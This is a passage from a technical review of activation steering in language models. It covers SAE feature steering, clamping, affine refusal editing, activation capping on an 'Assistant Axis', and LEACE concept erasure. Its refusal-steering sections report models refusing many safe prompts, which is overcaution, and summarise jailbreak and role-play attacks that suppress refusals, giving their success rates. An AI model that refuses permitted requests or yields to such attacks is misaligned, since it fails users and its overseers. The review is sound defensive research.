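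FGAA then filters the difference by dropping every feature that is active on more than 1% of tokens, along with features that respond most strongly to the marker at the start of a text. Of the rest, it keeps only the few with the largest positive and negative differences. To get a vector, it applies the SAE-TS formula with Chalnev and colleagues' map, using this weighted list in place of a single feature.

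On the 2B model, FGAA scored best on eight of the nine topics. On the 9B model, it scored best on only four, and on one topic, wanting to die, it scored lowest of the four methods. Soo and colleagues also searched for the best number of features to keep in FGAA, but did not tune the other methods this way.

They did check the 2B model for lost capabilities. Perplexity on ordinary web text began to rise at a steering strength of about 40 for every method. Accuracy on two sets of academic questions, MMLU and MMLU-Pro, stayed close to normal at strengths below 50, fell steeply between 50 and 150, and then approached zero. Random guessing would score 25% on MMLU, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers at the highest strengths.

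All four methods followed much the same pattern, which is discouraging for the idea that better vectors are gentler at a given strength. A better vector might still help by reaching the target at a lower strength. But SAE-TS produced its best London texts at a strength of 100, in the same model and layer, where accuracy was already falling fast. (Soo and colleagues used the vectors for anger, Christianity and conspiracies in the accuracy tests, so the London vector may behave differently.)

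*Information-Theoretic Design of Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (Morise, 2026) builds a steering vector by adding one SAE feature at a time. Each addition should bring the pattern of active features closer to that of a target set of texts. To limit disturbance, the method rejects features that would move the pattern too far from that of a reference set. Morise used it to make Llama 3.1 8B ask seven types of question, such as questions about causes or alternatives. At the best steering strength, more than 90% of the questions were of the intended type for four of the types. Fluency and format still deteriorated when the steering became strong.

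### AxBench and its finding about SAEs

*AxBench* is a broader test than the one with nine topics and a base model. It compares steering with prompting and fine-tuning on 500 concepts, using the chat versions of Gemma-2-2B and 9B. The concepts come from automatically written labels of SAE features. For each concept, the model answers ten everyday instructions at 14 steering strengths. The benchmark uses five of the instructions to choose the strength and the other five to compute the score.

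The score is the harmonic mean of the judge's grades for concept, instruction following and fluency, each from 0 to 2. Grades of 2, 2 and 1 give a score of 1.5. If any grade is 0, the score is 0, so an answer that discusses the concept perfectly but ignores the instruction scores 0.

Averaged over both models, prompting scored 0.894 and LoRA, a light form of fine-tuning, 0.615. CAA scored 0.239 and SAE decoder vectors just 0.165.

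*AxBench* also tested how well each direction detects its concept, and again a direction that detects a concept almost perfectly can be nearly useless for steering. Choosing the SAE feature that best detected the concept in labeled examples raised the detection score from 0.695 to 0.917, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. It did not improve steering, which scored 0.157. A linear probe scored 0.940 in detection and 0.098 in steering.

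ReFT-r1, a method introduced with the benchmark, trains a vector both to detect the concept and to make the model reproduce example answers that contain it. It adds the vector during steering in the same way as CAA, but its average score was 0.543, more than twice CAA's. Much of CAA's poor result must come from its choice of vector.

The SAE labels put SAEs at a further disadvantage. They mostly describe the text that activates a feature, so a test based on them would score the month feature on whether it produces months. *AxBench* attributes the SAEs' poor result partly to these labels.

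### Selecting features by their effect on the output

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025) argue in *SAEs Are Good for Steering* that the problem is which features people steer with. They distinguish input features, which mainly respond to patterns in the text so far, from output features, which mainly make certain next words more likely.

To find output features, they first list the 20 tokens that a decoder vector promotes most when projected directly onto the vocabulary. They then amplify the feature on a neutral prompt, "In my experience,", and look at the highest-ranked of these tokens. If that token has probability p and rank r in a vocabulary of V tokens, they compute

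P = (1 − r/V)p

The output score is P with the feature amplified minus P without amplification. Computing it takes one steered pass through the model per feature and requires no examples of the concept.

Two features illustrate the difference. One detects the word "primary" and has an output score of almost zero. Moderate steering with it had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if it were continuing the phrase "primary school". The other promotes the word "hair" and has an output score of 0.81. Steering with it at a suitable strength produced a sentence about a girl in a crowd whose hair was a mess, and steering too strongly made the model repeat "hair". Input features were typical of the first half of the network, and output features were typical of the last third.

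Arad and colleagues then removed features with low output scores from the *AxBench* test of Gemma-2-9B:

| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting | 1.075 | 1.072 |
| LoRA | 0.602 | 0.580 |
| ReFT-r1 | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| CAA | 0.322 | 0.158 |
| SAE, as reported by *AxBench* | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE, rerun by Arad and colleagues, all features | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE, rerun, output score of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |

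They describe this as a two- to threefold improvement, but their rerun with all features already scored well above the original result. They attribute that gap to different instructions or an unstable judge. Compared with the rerun, selecting features improved the score by 86% at layer 20 and 21% at layer 31.

The comparison with other methods is also uneven. Removing a feature removes its concept from the test, so the last row covers only concepts with a responsive feature, while the scores for prompting and LoRA cover every concept. The higher average doesn't help someone who needs one of the removed concepts.

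Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, choose features that, when amplified, greatly change the model's confidence in its most likely next tokens, in either direction. Across 90 SAEs on three models, this gave average scores of 0.289 to 0.399, compared with 0.233 to 0.292 for selection by output score and 0.133 to 0.171 for no selection. They tried groups of features of different sizes and kept the best one for each SAE, which probably inflates their scores somewhat.

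Wang and colleagues also found that SAEs with easily explained features steered only slightly better (a rank correlation of 0.30). How much an SAE gained from selection was almost unrelated to how easily its features could be explained (−0.07).

Both criteria select features with a strong effect, and neither penalizes unwanted effects. A feature that greatly increases the model's confidence in irrelevant words would score well on Wang and colleagues' measure. Duan works on the separate problem of predicting which features steer cleanly.

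### Where SAE steering stands now

Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) call *Steering LLMs?* a partial rebuttal of *AxBench*. They replaced the automatic feature labels with tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a group of question-and-answer forums. For example, they labeled a feature "baseball" if it was active mainly in posts with that tag. They kept the 50 best matches per forum and chose a separate steering strength for each feature.

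On Gemma-2-9B, steering with features from several forums then worked about as well as LoRA. Also using Arad and colleagues' output score to select features improved steering only modestly. Evidently, selecting features with well-chosen labels finds ones that cause what they detect, even without a causal test. This may hold mostly for popular topics, since the method only considers tags that occur at least 50 times. Jørgensen and Hansen could not steer Llama-3.1-8B well using its public SAEs.

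Prompting still scored higher than SAE steering. The gap had mostly closed on the concept grade alone, so most of prompting's remaining lead must come from instruction following and fluency. The side effect of steering was that the model expressed the concept but followed instructions less well and wrote less fluently. In one example, a feature for China was active while the model answered a question about places to visit in Montgomery, Alabama. The model recommended the Forbidden City and the Great Wall, and received full marks for the concept and none for following the instruction. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it more useful for research than for products.

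Vectors trained directly for steering have come closer to matching prompting. *Improved Representation Steering for Language Models* (Wu, Yu and colleagues, 2025) trains interventions on preferences between answers, both to promote a concept and to suppress it. On Gemma models with 2 to 27 billion parameters, these interventions substantially narrowed the gap between steering and prompting. When used to suppress a concept, they also kept working under manipulative prompts that made the model ignore an instruction to avoid the concept.

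Yang and colleagues' broader comparison covers 23 methods, including SAE features, ReFT-r1 and Wu and colleagues' method. Trained interventions tended to balance effect and side effects better than vectors computed directly from activations, but none beat prompting on both. Yang and colleagues also tested interventions built from English data on prompts in Chinese, Korean, Italian and Spanish. The effect on the target often persisted, but the answers became less fluent and less relevant.

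### What better scores say about side effects

Choosing a better vector gives large and consistent gains. With the same model, layer and type of edit, a different vector can more than double the score. Many earlier vectors were badly chosen, and they caused some of the damage blamed on steering in general.

Better vectors would not necessarily eliminate the remaining side effects. All these methods add a vector to a layer that represents many features, so the minimum of n/d − 1 on average interference still applies. The scores don't show how close any method has come to that minimum, because they don't measure effects on off-target concepts.

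At strengths above 160, well past the best setting, SAE-TS had the side effect of making nearly all the London texts about fashion shows and art exhibitions. The judge rated each text separately, so its ratings did not count this similarity against SAE-TS.

As the strength of SAE-TS increased, coherence at first rose from 0.64 to about 0.71. Chalnev and colleagues attributed this rise to the term that counteracts b. Steering with that term alone raised coherence to 0.72, while random vectors produced no similar gain. But the term also put a proper noun into almost every text. They suspect that the judge may have given higher scores because of the names. If so, the judge scored an unintended change in content as an improvement in quality.

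Studies that look for off-target changes directly find less favorable results. In *Insights into a radiology-specialised multimodal large language model with sparse autoencoders* (2025), a language model compared X-ray reports written with and without steering, and graded intended and unintended changes separately. Steering with SAE features caused more unintended changes than intended ones. Some of the unintended changes made medical sense, such as mentioning collapsed lung tissue along with the intended fluid around the lung, but most did not.

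*CorrSteer* (2025) offers more encouraging evidence, though only about answers to test questions. It steers with SAE features that correlate with correct answers. On MMLU, one version changed 879 of Gemma-2-2B's answers, and 21% of those changes turned a right answer into a wrong one. Fine-tuning reached similar accuracy but changed 2,724 answers, and the share of harmful changes was about twice as high. Because the accuracy was similar, this is evidence that careful selection can reduce damage. On the harder MMLU-Pro, however, between 41% and 50% of the changes from steering were harmful, depending on the version.

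Designers can also optimize a steering vector to reduce a side effect they know about in advance. *OPIUM* (2026) starts from an existing vector that has the side effect of making a model comply with harmful requests or refuse harmless ones. It adjusts the vector so that the model behaves as it did under the original vector on prompts where steering helps, and like a safer reference model where steering does harm. This reduced both problems without changing the model's weights.

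The method assumes that the wanted and unwanted effects can be separated, but *OPIUM* describes a case where they may not be. Suppose the vector is meant to make a model answer in French. The model should then refuse harmful requests in French too. If the reference model refuses in English, matching the reference model on those requests can weaken the vector's effect on the language of the answers.

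## Is it cleaner to set a concept's level than to add to it?

Once a designer has a direction for a concept, they still have to choose how far to move each activation along it. Addition moves every activation the same distance, while ablation and clamping move each one by an amount that depends on the concept's current level.

### Adding, zeroing and clamping on one number line

Suppose a concept has level 0 on one input, 3 on a second and 8 on a third, and the designer wants it at 5. The last column of this table shows a variant of clamping that raises levels below 5 to 5 and leaves higher ones unchanged.

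| Level before the edit | Add 5 | Set to 0 | Clamp to 5 | Floor at 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 3 | 8 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 8 | 13 | 0 | 5 | 8 |
| Mean squared change | 25 | 24.3 | 12.7 | 9.7 |

Adding 5 works for the first input but overshoots on the others, most of all where the concept was already strong. Clamping sets the concept to 5 on every input, which raises it on two and lowers it on the third, so someone who wanted more of the concept would get less of it on the third input.

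All four edits use the same direction, so their total squared interference in the idealized layer is proportional to the values in the bottom row. Clamping to 5 causes about half as much interference as adding 5, and the floor causes about 40% as much.

This advantage depends on what counts as an equal effect. If the behavior appears only once the level reaches 5, addition has to add 5 everywhere to be sure of it, and clamping is cleaner. But if only the average level matters, adding 1.33 to each input achieves the same average as clamping to 5, with a mean squared change of just 1.8. In general, clamping to a level c has a mean squared change of

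(c − μ)² + σ²

where μ is the average level before the edit and σ² is its variance. Addition needs only the first term to reach the same average. The second term is the cost of making all inputs alike.

Duan chose addition for the experiments on predicting side effects because a clamp can suppress a feature in some contexts and amplify it in others. One of Duan's measures is how consistently an edit pushes the output in one direction, and a clamp could score badly on it just because the edit changes sign.

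### How clamping works with an SAE

To clamp feature i to c, Templeton and colleagues replace its activity fᵢ(x) with c in the SAE's reconstruction of the activation x. They then add back the original error e(x), the part of x that the SAE doesn't explain. Everything else cancels, which leaves

x′ = x + (c − fᵢ(x))dᵢ

Clamping is therefore addition with a strength of c − fᵢ(x) instead of a fixed α. If the feature already has the value c, the activation doesn't change.

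Without the error term, the edit would also subtract e(x) from every activation, even where the clamp changes nothing. This error can be large, as it was in Claude 3 Sonnet, so much of the resulting damage could come from what the SAE fails to reconstruct rather than from changing the feature. *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) avoids the problem by adding the decoder vector directly to the activation, without using the SAE's reconstruction.

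Setting an SAE feature to zero also differs from directional ablation. Suppose that in the earlier triangle of three directions in a plane, only feature 2 is active, at strength 1. The reading along feature 1's direction is −1/2, entirely because of its overlap with feature 2. Directional ablation of feature 1 brings this reading to zero, but also lowers the reading for feature 2 from 1 to 3/4. With an accurate SAE, feature 1 would be inactive, so setting it to zero would change nothing. Setting SAE features to zero can therefore avoid interference without a wider layer, but this depends on the SAE correctly separating a feature's own contribution from overlap.

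Clamping a feature to a high value is almost the same as adding a fixed amount to it. Templeton and colleagues usually had to clamp features outside their observed range to get interesting results. Clamping the Golden Gate Bridge feature to 10 times its maximum made Claude identify itself as the bridge. The feature's natural activity lies between 0 and its maximum, so this clamp always adds between 9 and 10 times the maximum. Templeton and colleagues suspect that such large values are necessary because a concept normally activates several related features together, while the clamp changes only one.

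When the concept is absent, adding c, clamping to c and setting a floor at c are the same edit. This may explain why *AxBench* found that "minimum clamping", which raises a feature only if it is below the target value, made no significant difference. The benchmark steers answers to everyday instructions, most of which have nothing to do with the concept, so the feature would rarely have a high value for the floor to preserve.

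No published study seems to have compared adding and clamping at equal on-target effect. The number line suggests that such a comparison should use inputs on which the concept's level varies widely, since the two operations hardly differ otherwise.

### A refusal feature in Phi-3 Mini

The best-documented side effects of clamping are in *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders* (O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues, 2024). The team wanted Microsoft's small model Phi-3 Mini to refuse more unsafe requests, and trained an SAE with 24,576 features on the output of its sixth layer. To find candidates, they had the model refuse one dangerous request and listed the 52 features active on at least two tokens of the refusal. They clamped each feature to 12 on a sample of 250 prompts and chose the one that increased refusals of unsafe prompts the most.

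The table compares the results at two clamp values with those of a system prompt, a standing instruction to be responsible. WildGuard is a set of safe and unsafe prompts, many of them written to mislead the model. TruthfulQA, used here alongside MMLU and GSM8K, covers popular misconceptions.

| | No steering | Clamp at 10 | Clamp at 12 | System prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe WildGuard prompts refused | 58.3% | 90.7% | 96.0% | 69.5% |
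| Safe WildGuard prompts refused | 6.0% | 40.6% | 68.4% | 18.1% |
| MMLU accuracy | 68.8% | 58.6% | 36.0% | 68.0% |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 65.0% | 60.1% | 53.8% | 67.2% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 82.5% | 70.0% | 35.6% | 83.5% |

It is unsurprising that steering with a refusal feature makes the model refuse more safe prompts. The loss of accuracy is harder to explain, because O'Brien and colleagues found no refusals among the steered model's benchmark answers. Accuracy fell in every MMLU category, including mathematics, and the model became strongly biased toward answer C.

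The system prompt had a much smaller effect on WildGuard, so that comparison is not between equal effects. But when attackers worked up to a harmful request over several turns, they succeeded 29% of the time against the system prompt and 33% against the clamp at 12. On that task, the prompt protected at least as well, with almost no loss of accuracy.

### Is refusal entangled with general ability?

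O'Brien and colleagues suggest that refusal features may be more entangled with general abilities than researchers assumed. If so, the side effects would come from how the model uses refusal, and a better edit could not remove them. But their later experiments suggest a broader problem with the edits themselves.

O'Brien and colleagues repeated the test with a feature for Western philosophy, which has no obvious connection to safety. Amplifying it could reduce accuracy even more than amplifying refusal. The model's answers also contained irrelevant philosophy and invented facts, such as the claim that the computer scientist Alan Turing created the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. They conclude that the losses reflect a limitation of feature steering in general. Adding a random direction at the same strength would be a useful control. If it did similar damage, the strength of the steering would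 explain the losses better than the meaning of either feature.

Phi-3 Mini has a second refusal feature with different side effects. Clamping it to 12 raised refusals to 79.1% of unsafe prompts and 19.5% of safe ones. GSM8K accuracy fell only to 76.9%, a smaller drop than with the first feature, but the second feature also caused fewer refusals. MMLU accuracy fell to 57.5%, slightly below the result with the first feature clamped to 10, even though that setting produced far more refusals.

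The results for Llama 3.1 8B allow a fairer comparison. O'Brien and colleagues tested two refusal features at many clamp values, and at one pair of values both features produced exactly the same refusal rate on unsafe WildGuard prompts.

| | No steering | Feature 22992 at 2.5 | Feature 28305 at 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe prompts refused | 59.8% | 76.5% | 76.5% |
| Safe prompts refused | 3.1% | 7.9% | 8.5% |
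| MMLU accuracy | 68.0% | 62.0% | 63.4% |
| TruthfulQA accuracy | 68.7% | 52.8% | 67.3% |
| GSM8K accuracy | 78.9% | 38.9% | 76.6% |

Both features raise refusals equally, but one lowers the GSM8K score by 40 points and the other by about 2. The rise in refusals can't explain this difference, so most of the first feature's damage to math must come from something particular to that feature, such as its direction or the strength it needs. The two features lower MMLU scores by similar amounts, so some of that damage could be common to any edit that raises refusals this much, at least at this layer.

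The better feature also has a narrow safe range of clamp values. At values from 0.5 to 1.5, GSM8K accuracy was slightly higher than without steering. Raising the clamp from 2 to 3 reduced accuracy from 76.6% to 7.1%, while the refusal rate on unsafe prompts rose by less than 6 percentage points. Either failing thresholds or activations outside their usual range could have caused this drop in accuracy, as with the sudden rise in perplexity under strong steering.

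Clamping two features to low values can also keep steering within the safe range. O'Brien and colleagues clamped both Phi-3 refusal features to 5 and tested the model against automatically optimized strings of text that suppress refusals. The attack's success rate fell from 53.8% to 8%, MMLU accuracy fell by 4.6 points, and GSM8K accuracy rose slightly. However, the attacker had optimized the strings against the unsteered model, so an attacker who knew about the steering might do better. With both features clamped to 12, MMLU accuracy was 26%, about as good as guessing.

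Two more checks help narrow down the cause. When O'Brien and colleagues passed activations through the SAE without clamping anything, MMLU accuracy fell by only 2.3 points and the other two scores rose, so poor reconstruction is not the cause. They also multiplied the first refusal feature's level instead of clamping it, which leaves an absent concept at 0 on the number line. Multiplying by 100 slightly increased refusals of safe prompts and did not affect overall accuracy, but MMLU accuracy dropped sharply once the factor exceeded 500.

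Multiplying the feature by 100 had so little effect that its natural level on most benchmark questions must have been tiny, probably below 0.1. Clamping it to 10 was therefore almost the same as adding 10, so the study is good evidence that strong steering with a single feature is harmful, but it provides little evidence on whether clamping is better or worse than adding. When used to raise a concept, clamping gives the largest push to inputs where the concept is absent, which are often the ones that should stay unchanged. O'Brien and colleagues recovered much of the lost accuracy by clamping only on prompts that a classifier judged unsafe.

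### Why zero can be the wrong reference point

Lowering a concept raises a different problem, which is knowing what level means the concept is absent. For an SAE feature, zero is a reasonable choice because most features are inactive on most tokens, and the SAE's constant b absorbs what typical activations have in common. A difference-in-means direction has no natural zero. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs Is an Affine Function*, point out that typical activations are often far from the origin, and that a behavior isn't necessarily absent at its usual level.

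Their method, affine concept editing, measures the concept from a reference point instead. Let r⁻ be the mean activation on examples without the behavior and r⁺ the mean on examples with it. For any vector v, the part that lies along a direction r is

proj_r(v) = ((v·r)/|r|²) r

Directional ablation subtracts this part and leaves nothing in its place. Marshall and colleagues derive a replacement in three steps:

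1. Choose a reference point v₀ and write the activation as v₀, plus a part of v − v₀ perpendicular to r, plus a multiple of r. Replacing that multiple with a chosen number α gives v′ = v − proj_r(v) + proj_r(v₀) + αr.
2. Require that α = 0 gives the edited activations the same component along r as the average example without the behavior. This is the case if proj_r(v₀) = proj_r(r⁻).
3. Require that α = 1 gives them the component of the average example with the behavior. This fixes the length of r, so that r = r⁺ − r⁻.

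The result is

v′ = v − proj_r(v) + proj_r(r⁻) + αr

The edit sets the activation's component along the difference-in-means direction to a chosen value, on a scale where 0 and 1 are the two measured averages. It is called "affine" because it includes a constant term, proj_r(r⁻), which a purely linear edit lacks.

Suppose that prompts the model answers have an average component of 20 along r, and prompts it refuses have an average of 26. Consider two prompts at 21 and 25:

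| Component before the edit | Add r | Directional ablation | Affine edit, α = 0 | Affine edit, α = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 21 | 27 | 0 | 20 | 26 |
| 25 | 31 | 0 | 20 | 26 |

Ablation should make the model answer both prompts, but it moves their level far below that of any normal prompt. The mean squared change is 533, compared with 13 for the affine edit at α = 0. In the idealized layer, ablation would cause about 40 times as much interference with no added benefit. If the average without the behavior is near zero, ablation and the affine edit at α = 0 are nearly the same, which may be why plain ablation works well in many models.

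Marshall and colleagues tested the method on refusal in ten open models, with Llama 3 70B judging whether each answer was a refusal. They edited every token at one layer near the middle of the network. The affine edit and plain ablation differed most clearly in a version of RWKV v5, a recurrent model that reads text one token at a time and carries a summary forward instead of looking back at earlier tokens. Ablation made it write strings of numbers and word fragments, while the affine edit produced coherent text. They inspected the activations and found that ablation was a much stronger intervention in this model than in Llama 2.

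Since the two edits differ only in where they place the activation along r, the nonsense must have come from moving it too far. The experiment doesn't show whether the harm came from overlapping features or from activations leaving their usual range. Either way, a different edit avoided the damage without changing how the model stores its features.

In Llama 3 8B, the affine edit mainly made the result more predictable. With CAA, refusal depended on the prompt as well as on α. With the affine edit, refusal rates for harmful and harmless prompts were much closer at each value of α, and nearly equal at −0.5 and 1.5. This is useful for a designer who wants full control over a behavior, but not for one who only wants to make a model somewhat more cautious, because the model no longer distinguishes as well between harmful and harmless prompts. The tests measured refusal rather than accuracy on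 unrelated tasks, so apart from the gain in coherence, they don't show whether the edit has fewer side effects.

Fernández Burda, Aranguri and colleagues (2026) had less success with ProGen2, a transformer that generates protein sequences, when they tried to make it produce fewer toxic ones in *Inference-Time Toxicity Mitigation in Protein Language Models*. When they edited all layers, adding the toxicity direction and ablating it both lowered predicted toxicity. Opposite edits should have opposite effects, so the drop probably came from general damage to the sequences. The affine edit degraded quality similarly, and toxicity did not rise or fall steadily as α changed.

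A linear classifier could nevertheless detect toxicity well from the activations of the later layers. The direction may have been useful for detecting toxicity but not for steering, like the SAE features that detect a concept but don't produce it. A better reference point can correct how far an edit moves the activations, but it can't make up for a direction that doesn't control the behavior.

### Capping only what leaves the normal range

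To prevent unusual behavior, a designer can set a floor or ceiling on a concept's level at the edge of its normal range and leave levels within that range unchanged. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) use this method, which they call activation capping, to keep chat models in their usual role as a helpful assistant.

To find the direction, they had each model answer the same questions as itself and in the role of up to 275 characters, such as a consultant, a jester or a ghost. The Assistant Axis is the model's mean activation as itself minus the mean over the roles it fully adopted. With v as the axis, scaled to length one, the edit is

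h′ = h − v · min(h·v − τ, 0)

If h·v is at least τ, the minimum is zero, so nothing changes. If h·v is lower, the edit raises it to τ. With τ = 5, levels of 0, 3 and 8 become 5, 5 and 8, as in the last column of the first table.

Lu and colleagues tried several values of the floor τ and several ranges of layers. The best floor was the 25th percentile of the levels in their sample, close to the average level of ordinary assistant answers. Capping was useful only when they applied it at several layers at once (8 of the 64 layers in Qwen 3 32B and 16 of the 80 in Llama 3.3 70B).

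The cap reduced harmful answers by nearly 60% on 1,100 prompts that tell the model to play a character likely to comply with harmful requests. It did not lower performance on four benchmarks, which cover instruction following, general knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence, and a few scores rose slightly.

This is a far better result than the one for Phi-3, but the two studies differ in their models, directions, layers and measures of success, so the floor may not explain the whole difference. The floor probably has few side effects because ordinary tasks need little correction. In simulated conversations, the models stayed within the assistant's usual range when the topic was coding or writing, but drifted out of it in therapy-like conversations and in philosophical ones about the nature of AI. Adding a fixed vector would have steered the coding answers as strongly as the others.

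The finding of no loss may be due in part to luck, because Lu and colleagues chose the settings partly by their scores on the same four benchmarks. When Raj selected additive steering settings that kept losses within 1%, only 37.5% of them stayed within that limit on held-out data, compared with 72.7% for a limit of 3%. The four benchmarks also don't test creative writing, where a side effect is likely. Requests to write in a particular author's voice were among the messages that moved models away from the assistant's range, so the cap could make fiction less distinctive.

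A floor also needs a definition of normal that holds for all inputs. *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space* (Yoo, Rozen and Harris, 2026) tested this by measuring Qwen3-32B's average level on the English Assistant Axis when it answered in each of 31 languages without playing a role. Only the English average was above the floor set with English data. Applying that floor would raise the average activation in the other 30 languages, generally most in those with the least text on the web. An edit meant for exceptional cases would apply almost constantly in these languages.

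The directions of axes built separately for each language differ too. The Spanish axis had a cosine similarity of 0.91 with the English one, but the Swahili axis had a similarity of only 0.38, where 1 means the same direction and 0 a right angle. Two independent Swahili runs had a similarity of 0.89 with each other, so sampling noise explains little of the gap. Even so, the English axis worked nearly as well for steering. When Yoo and colleagues steered away from the assistant in nine languages, using each language's own axis raised the rate of harmful assistance by only 2.1 percentage points more than using the English axis. The misplaced floor may therefore be a bigger problem than the imperfect direction, and setting a separate floor for each language would be an easy correction.

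The low readings have two possible explanations. The model may be less firmly in its assistant role in these languages, which would fit the finding that it is easier to manipulate in them. Or the English axis may overlap with features of the languages themselves, so that writing in Swahili lowers the reading even if the role hasn't changed. In that case, interference would affect both the measurement that triggers the edit and the edit itself.

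Other caps use a different measure of what is normal. *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports* (2026) sets a floor on the cosine between already steered activations and a direction for coherent English. The floor lies between the values typical of a model describing a concept in coherent English and those of a model acting the concept out. Doubling an activation's length doubles its component along a direction but leaves the cosine unchanged. A cosine floor can therefore detect when a large added vector has made the coherent-English component a small part of the activation, even if that component is as large as before.

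## What is the smallest edit that erases a concept?

Directional ablation with an accurate difference-in-means vector hides a two-way concept, such as harmful versus harmless, from every linear predictor. Many other edits do the same, but they differ in how much else they change. In *LEACE* (2023), Nora Belrose and colleagues introduced least-squares concept erasure, which hides the concept while moving activations as little as possible on average. Comparing it with cruder methods shows how much of their damage comes from moving activations further than necessary.

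### Why equal averages hide a concept

A concept is linearly guarded when no linear predictor can predict it from the activations better than a constant guess. The central theorem in *LEACE* is that this holds exactly when the activations have the same mean in every class of the concept.

A linear predictor's average output over a class equals its output at the class mean. The losses used to train such predictors are convex, so the average loss over a class is at least as large as the loss at the average output (Jensen's inequality). Replacing each activation with its class mean therefore never increases the predictor's average loss. If the class means are equal, this replacement makes every input the same, so a linear predictor can do no better than a constant prediction.

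If the means differ, a predictor can always get a lower loss than the best constant guess by adding a small enough weight along the difference between them. The weight raises a class's score on inputs where that class is more common and lowers it on the others.

Equal means are the same thing as zero covariance between activations and labels. Let zⱼ be 1 for inputs in class j and 0 for all others. For each coordinate xᵢ of the activation,

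Cov(xᵢ, zⱼ) = P(zⱼ = 1) · (E[xᵢ | zⱼ = 1] − E[xᵢ])

The covariance between the representation and a class's indicator is zero exactly when the class mean equals the overall mean. A designer therefore only has to bring these covariances to zero, without testing any predictors.

The guarantee covers a predictor's loss rather than its accuracy. Suppose one class has the values 1, 1 and −2, and the other has −1, −1 and 2. Both means are zero, so a linear predictor trained on these values can't achieve a lower loss than one that ignores them. But guessing the class from the sign would be right two-thirds of the time.

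### Whiten, project, unwhiten

An edit of the form x′ = Px + b changes the covariance of activations and labels from Σ_xz to PΣ_xz. It erases the concept if PΣ_xz = 0. This condition fixes which directions the edit must remove, but not where the activations end up. LEACE uses that freedom to minimize the mean squared distance between x′ and x:

x′ = x − W⁺ΠW(x − μ)

Here μ is the mean activation, and W is the whitening matrix, the (pseudo)inverse square root of the activations' covariance matrix Σ. The matrix Π projects onto the directions that covary with the concept after whitening, and W⁺ reverses W. The edit has three steps:

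1. Whiten the activations, so that every direction has variance 1 and no two coordinates are correlated.
2. Project out the directions that covary with the concept.
3. Unwhiten the result to restore the original scale and correlations.

Whitening gives the smallest edit because it splits each original coordinate into uncorrelated contributions. The edit must remove the contributions that covary with the concept, and changing any others would make the edit larger.

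For a concept with two classes, and a Σ that has an inverse, the formula simplifies. Let δ be the difference between the class means. Then

x′ = x − [δᵀΣ⁻¹(x − μ) / δᵀΣ⁻¹δ] δ

LEACE thus moves activations along the difference-in-means direction δ, as ablation does, but by a different amount. The amount differs because LEACE measures the concept along Σ⁻¹δ instead of δ, which gives less weight to directions that vary for other reasons.

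### A worked example

The following example is adapted from *LEACE*. Let x₂ and the concept z each be +1 or −1, independently and with equal probability, and let x₁ = x₂ + z. The activations then have the covariance matrix

Σ = [[2, 1], [1, 1]]

and the concept covaries only with the first coordinate. An orthogonal projection removes that coordinate and sends (x₁, x₂) to (0, x₂). LEACE sends it to (x₂, x₂).

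| Activation | z | After LEACE | Squared change | After orthogonal projection | Squared change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | +1 | (1, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | 4 |
| (0, 1) | −1 | (1, 1) | 1 | (0, 1) | 0 |
| (0, −1) | +1 | (−1, −1) | 1 | (0, −1) | 0 |
| (−2, −1) | −1 | (−1, −1) | 1 | (0, −1) | 4 |
| Mean | | | 1 | | 2 |

For the activation (2, 1), whitening gives about (1.34, 0.45). The projection subtracts (0.89, −0.45), which leaves (0.45, 0.89), and unwhitening turns this into (1, 1).

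The first coordinate contains both the concept and a copy of x₂. Orthogonal projection deletes both, while LEACE restores the copy from the second coordinate. LEACE is an oblique projection, because it doesn't move activations at a right angle to the line they end up on.

Both edits leave the same information, x₂. The restored copy helps only later computation that already reads x₂ from the first coordinate. The later layers of a trained language model may well do this, since nobody retrains them after the edit.

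### What the guarantee says about interference

LEACE also minimizes every other squared distance that gives directions fixed weights, so no other edit of the form Px + b that erases the concept can change any fixed linear reading r·x less in mean square. For a two-class concept, LEACE and mean-centered ablation change the same readings, but LEACE changes them all less, by the same factor (two in the example).

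LEACE doesn't remove interference from overlapping directions. In the idealized layer with evenly spread features, suppose all features are independent and have equal variance. The activations are then already white up to a constant factor, so LEACE is the same as directional ablation. For every unit of variance it removes from the target feature, it also removes n/d − 1 units from other features. LEACE can avoid damage caused by ignoring correlations, but it has no advantage over directional ablation in a layer where only the overlaps cause damage.

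Correlated concepts cause side effects even when their directions don't overlap. If formal texts tend to be longer, erasing formality also changes a probe's estimate of length, just as steering with a formality vector that also encodes length makes answers longer.

### Gender and parts of speech in BERT

*LEACE* first tested erasing gender from the last-layer representations of short biographies in BERT, an older language model that encodes whole texts rather than generating them. Only LEACE reduced gender prediction to chance with a small edit, removing a single dimension. RLACE, which searches for a projection by gradient descent, came close but took about 100 times as long. INLP, which repeatedly trains a classifier and removes the direction it uses, fell well short.

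The side effects were small. Accuracy at predicting a person's profession fell from 79.3% to 77.3%. The gap between how often the classifier recognized men's and women's professions, combined over all professions, fell from 0.198 to 0.084. Retraining the classifier on the edited activations raised its accuracy to 78.1% but widened the gap to 0.158. Linear guardedness equalizes a linear predictor's average scores for men and women overall, but not within each profession.

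A second experiment shows how side effects can mislead researchers. Earlier work had erased part-of-speech information from one BERT layer at a time to find out where the model uses it. After 20 rounds, INLP had removed 360 dimensions without fully erasing this information, and it did the most damage at layer 6. LEACE removed only 17 dimensions, and its effect was mild until layer 8 and largest at layer 11. INLP's peak at layer 6 may therefore have reflected the hundreds of other dimensions it removed.

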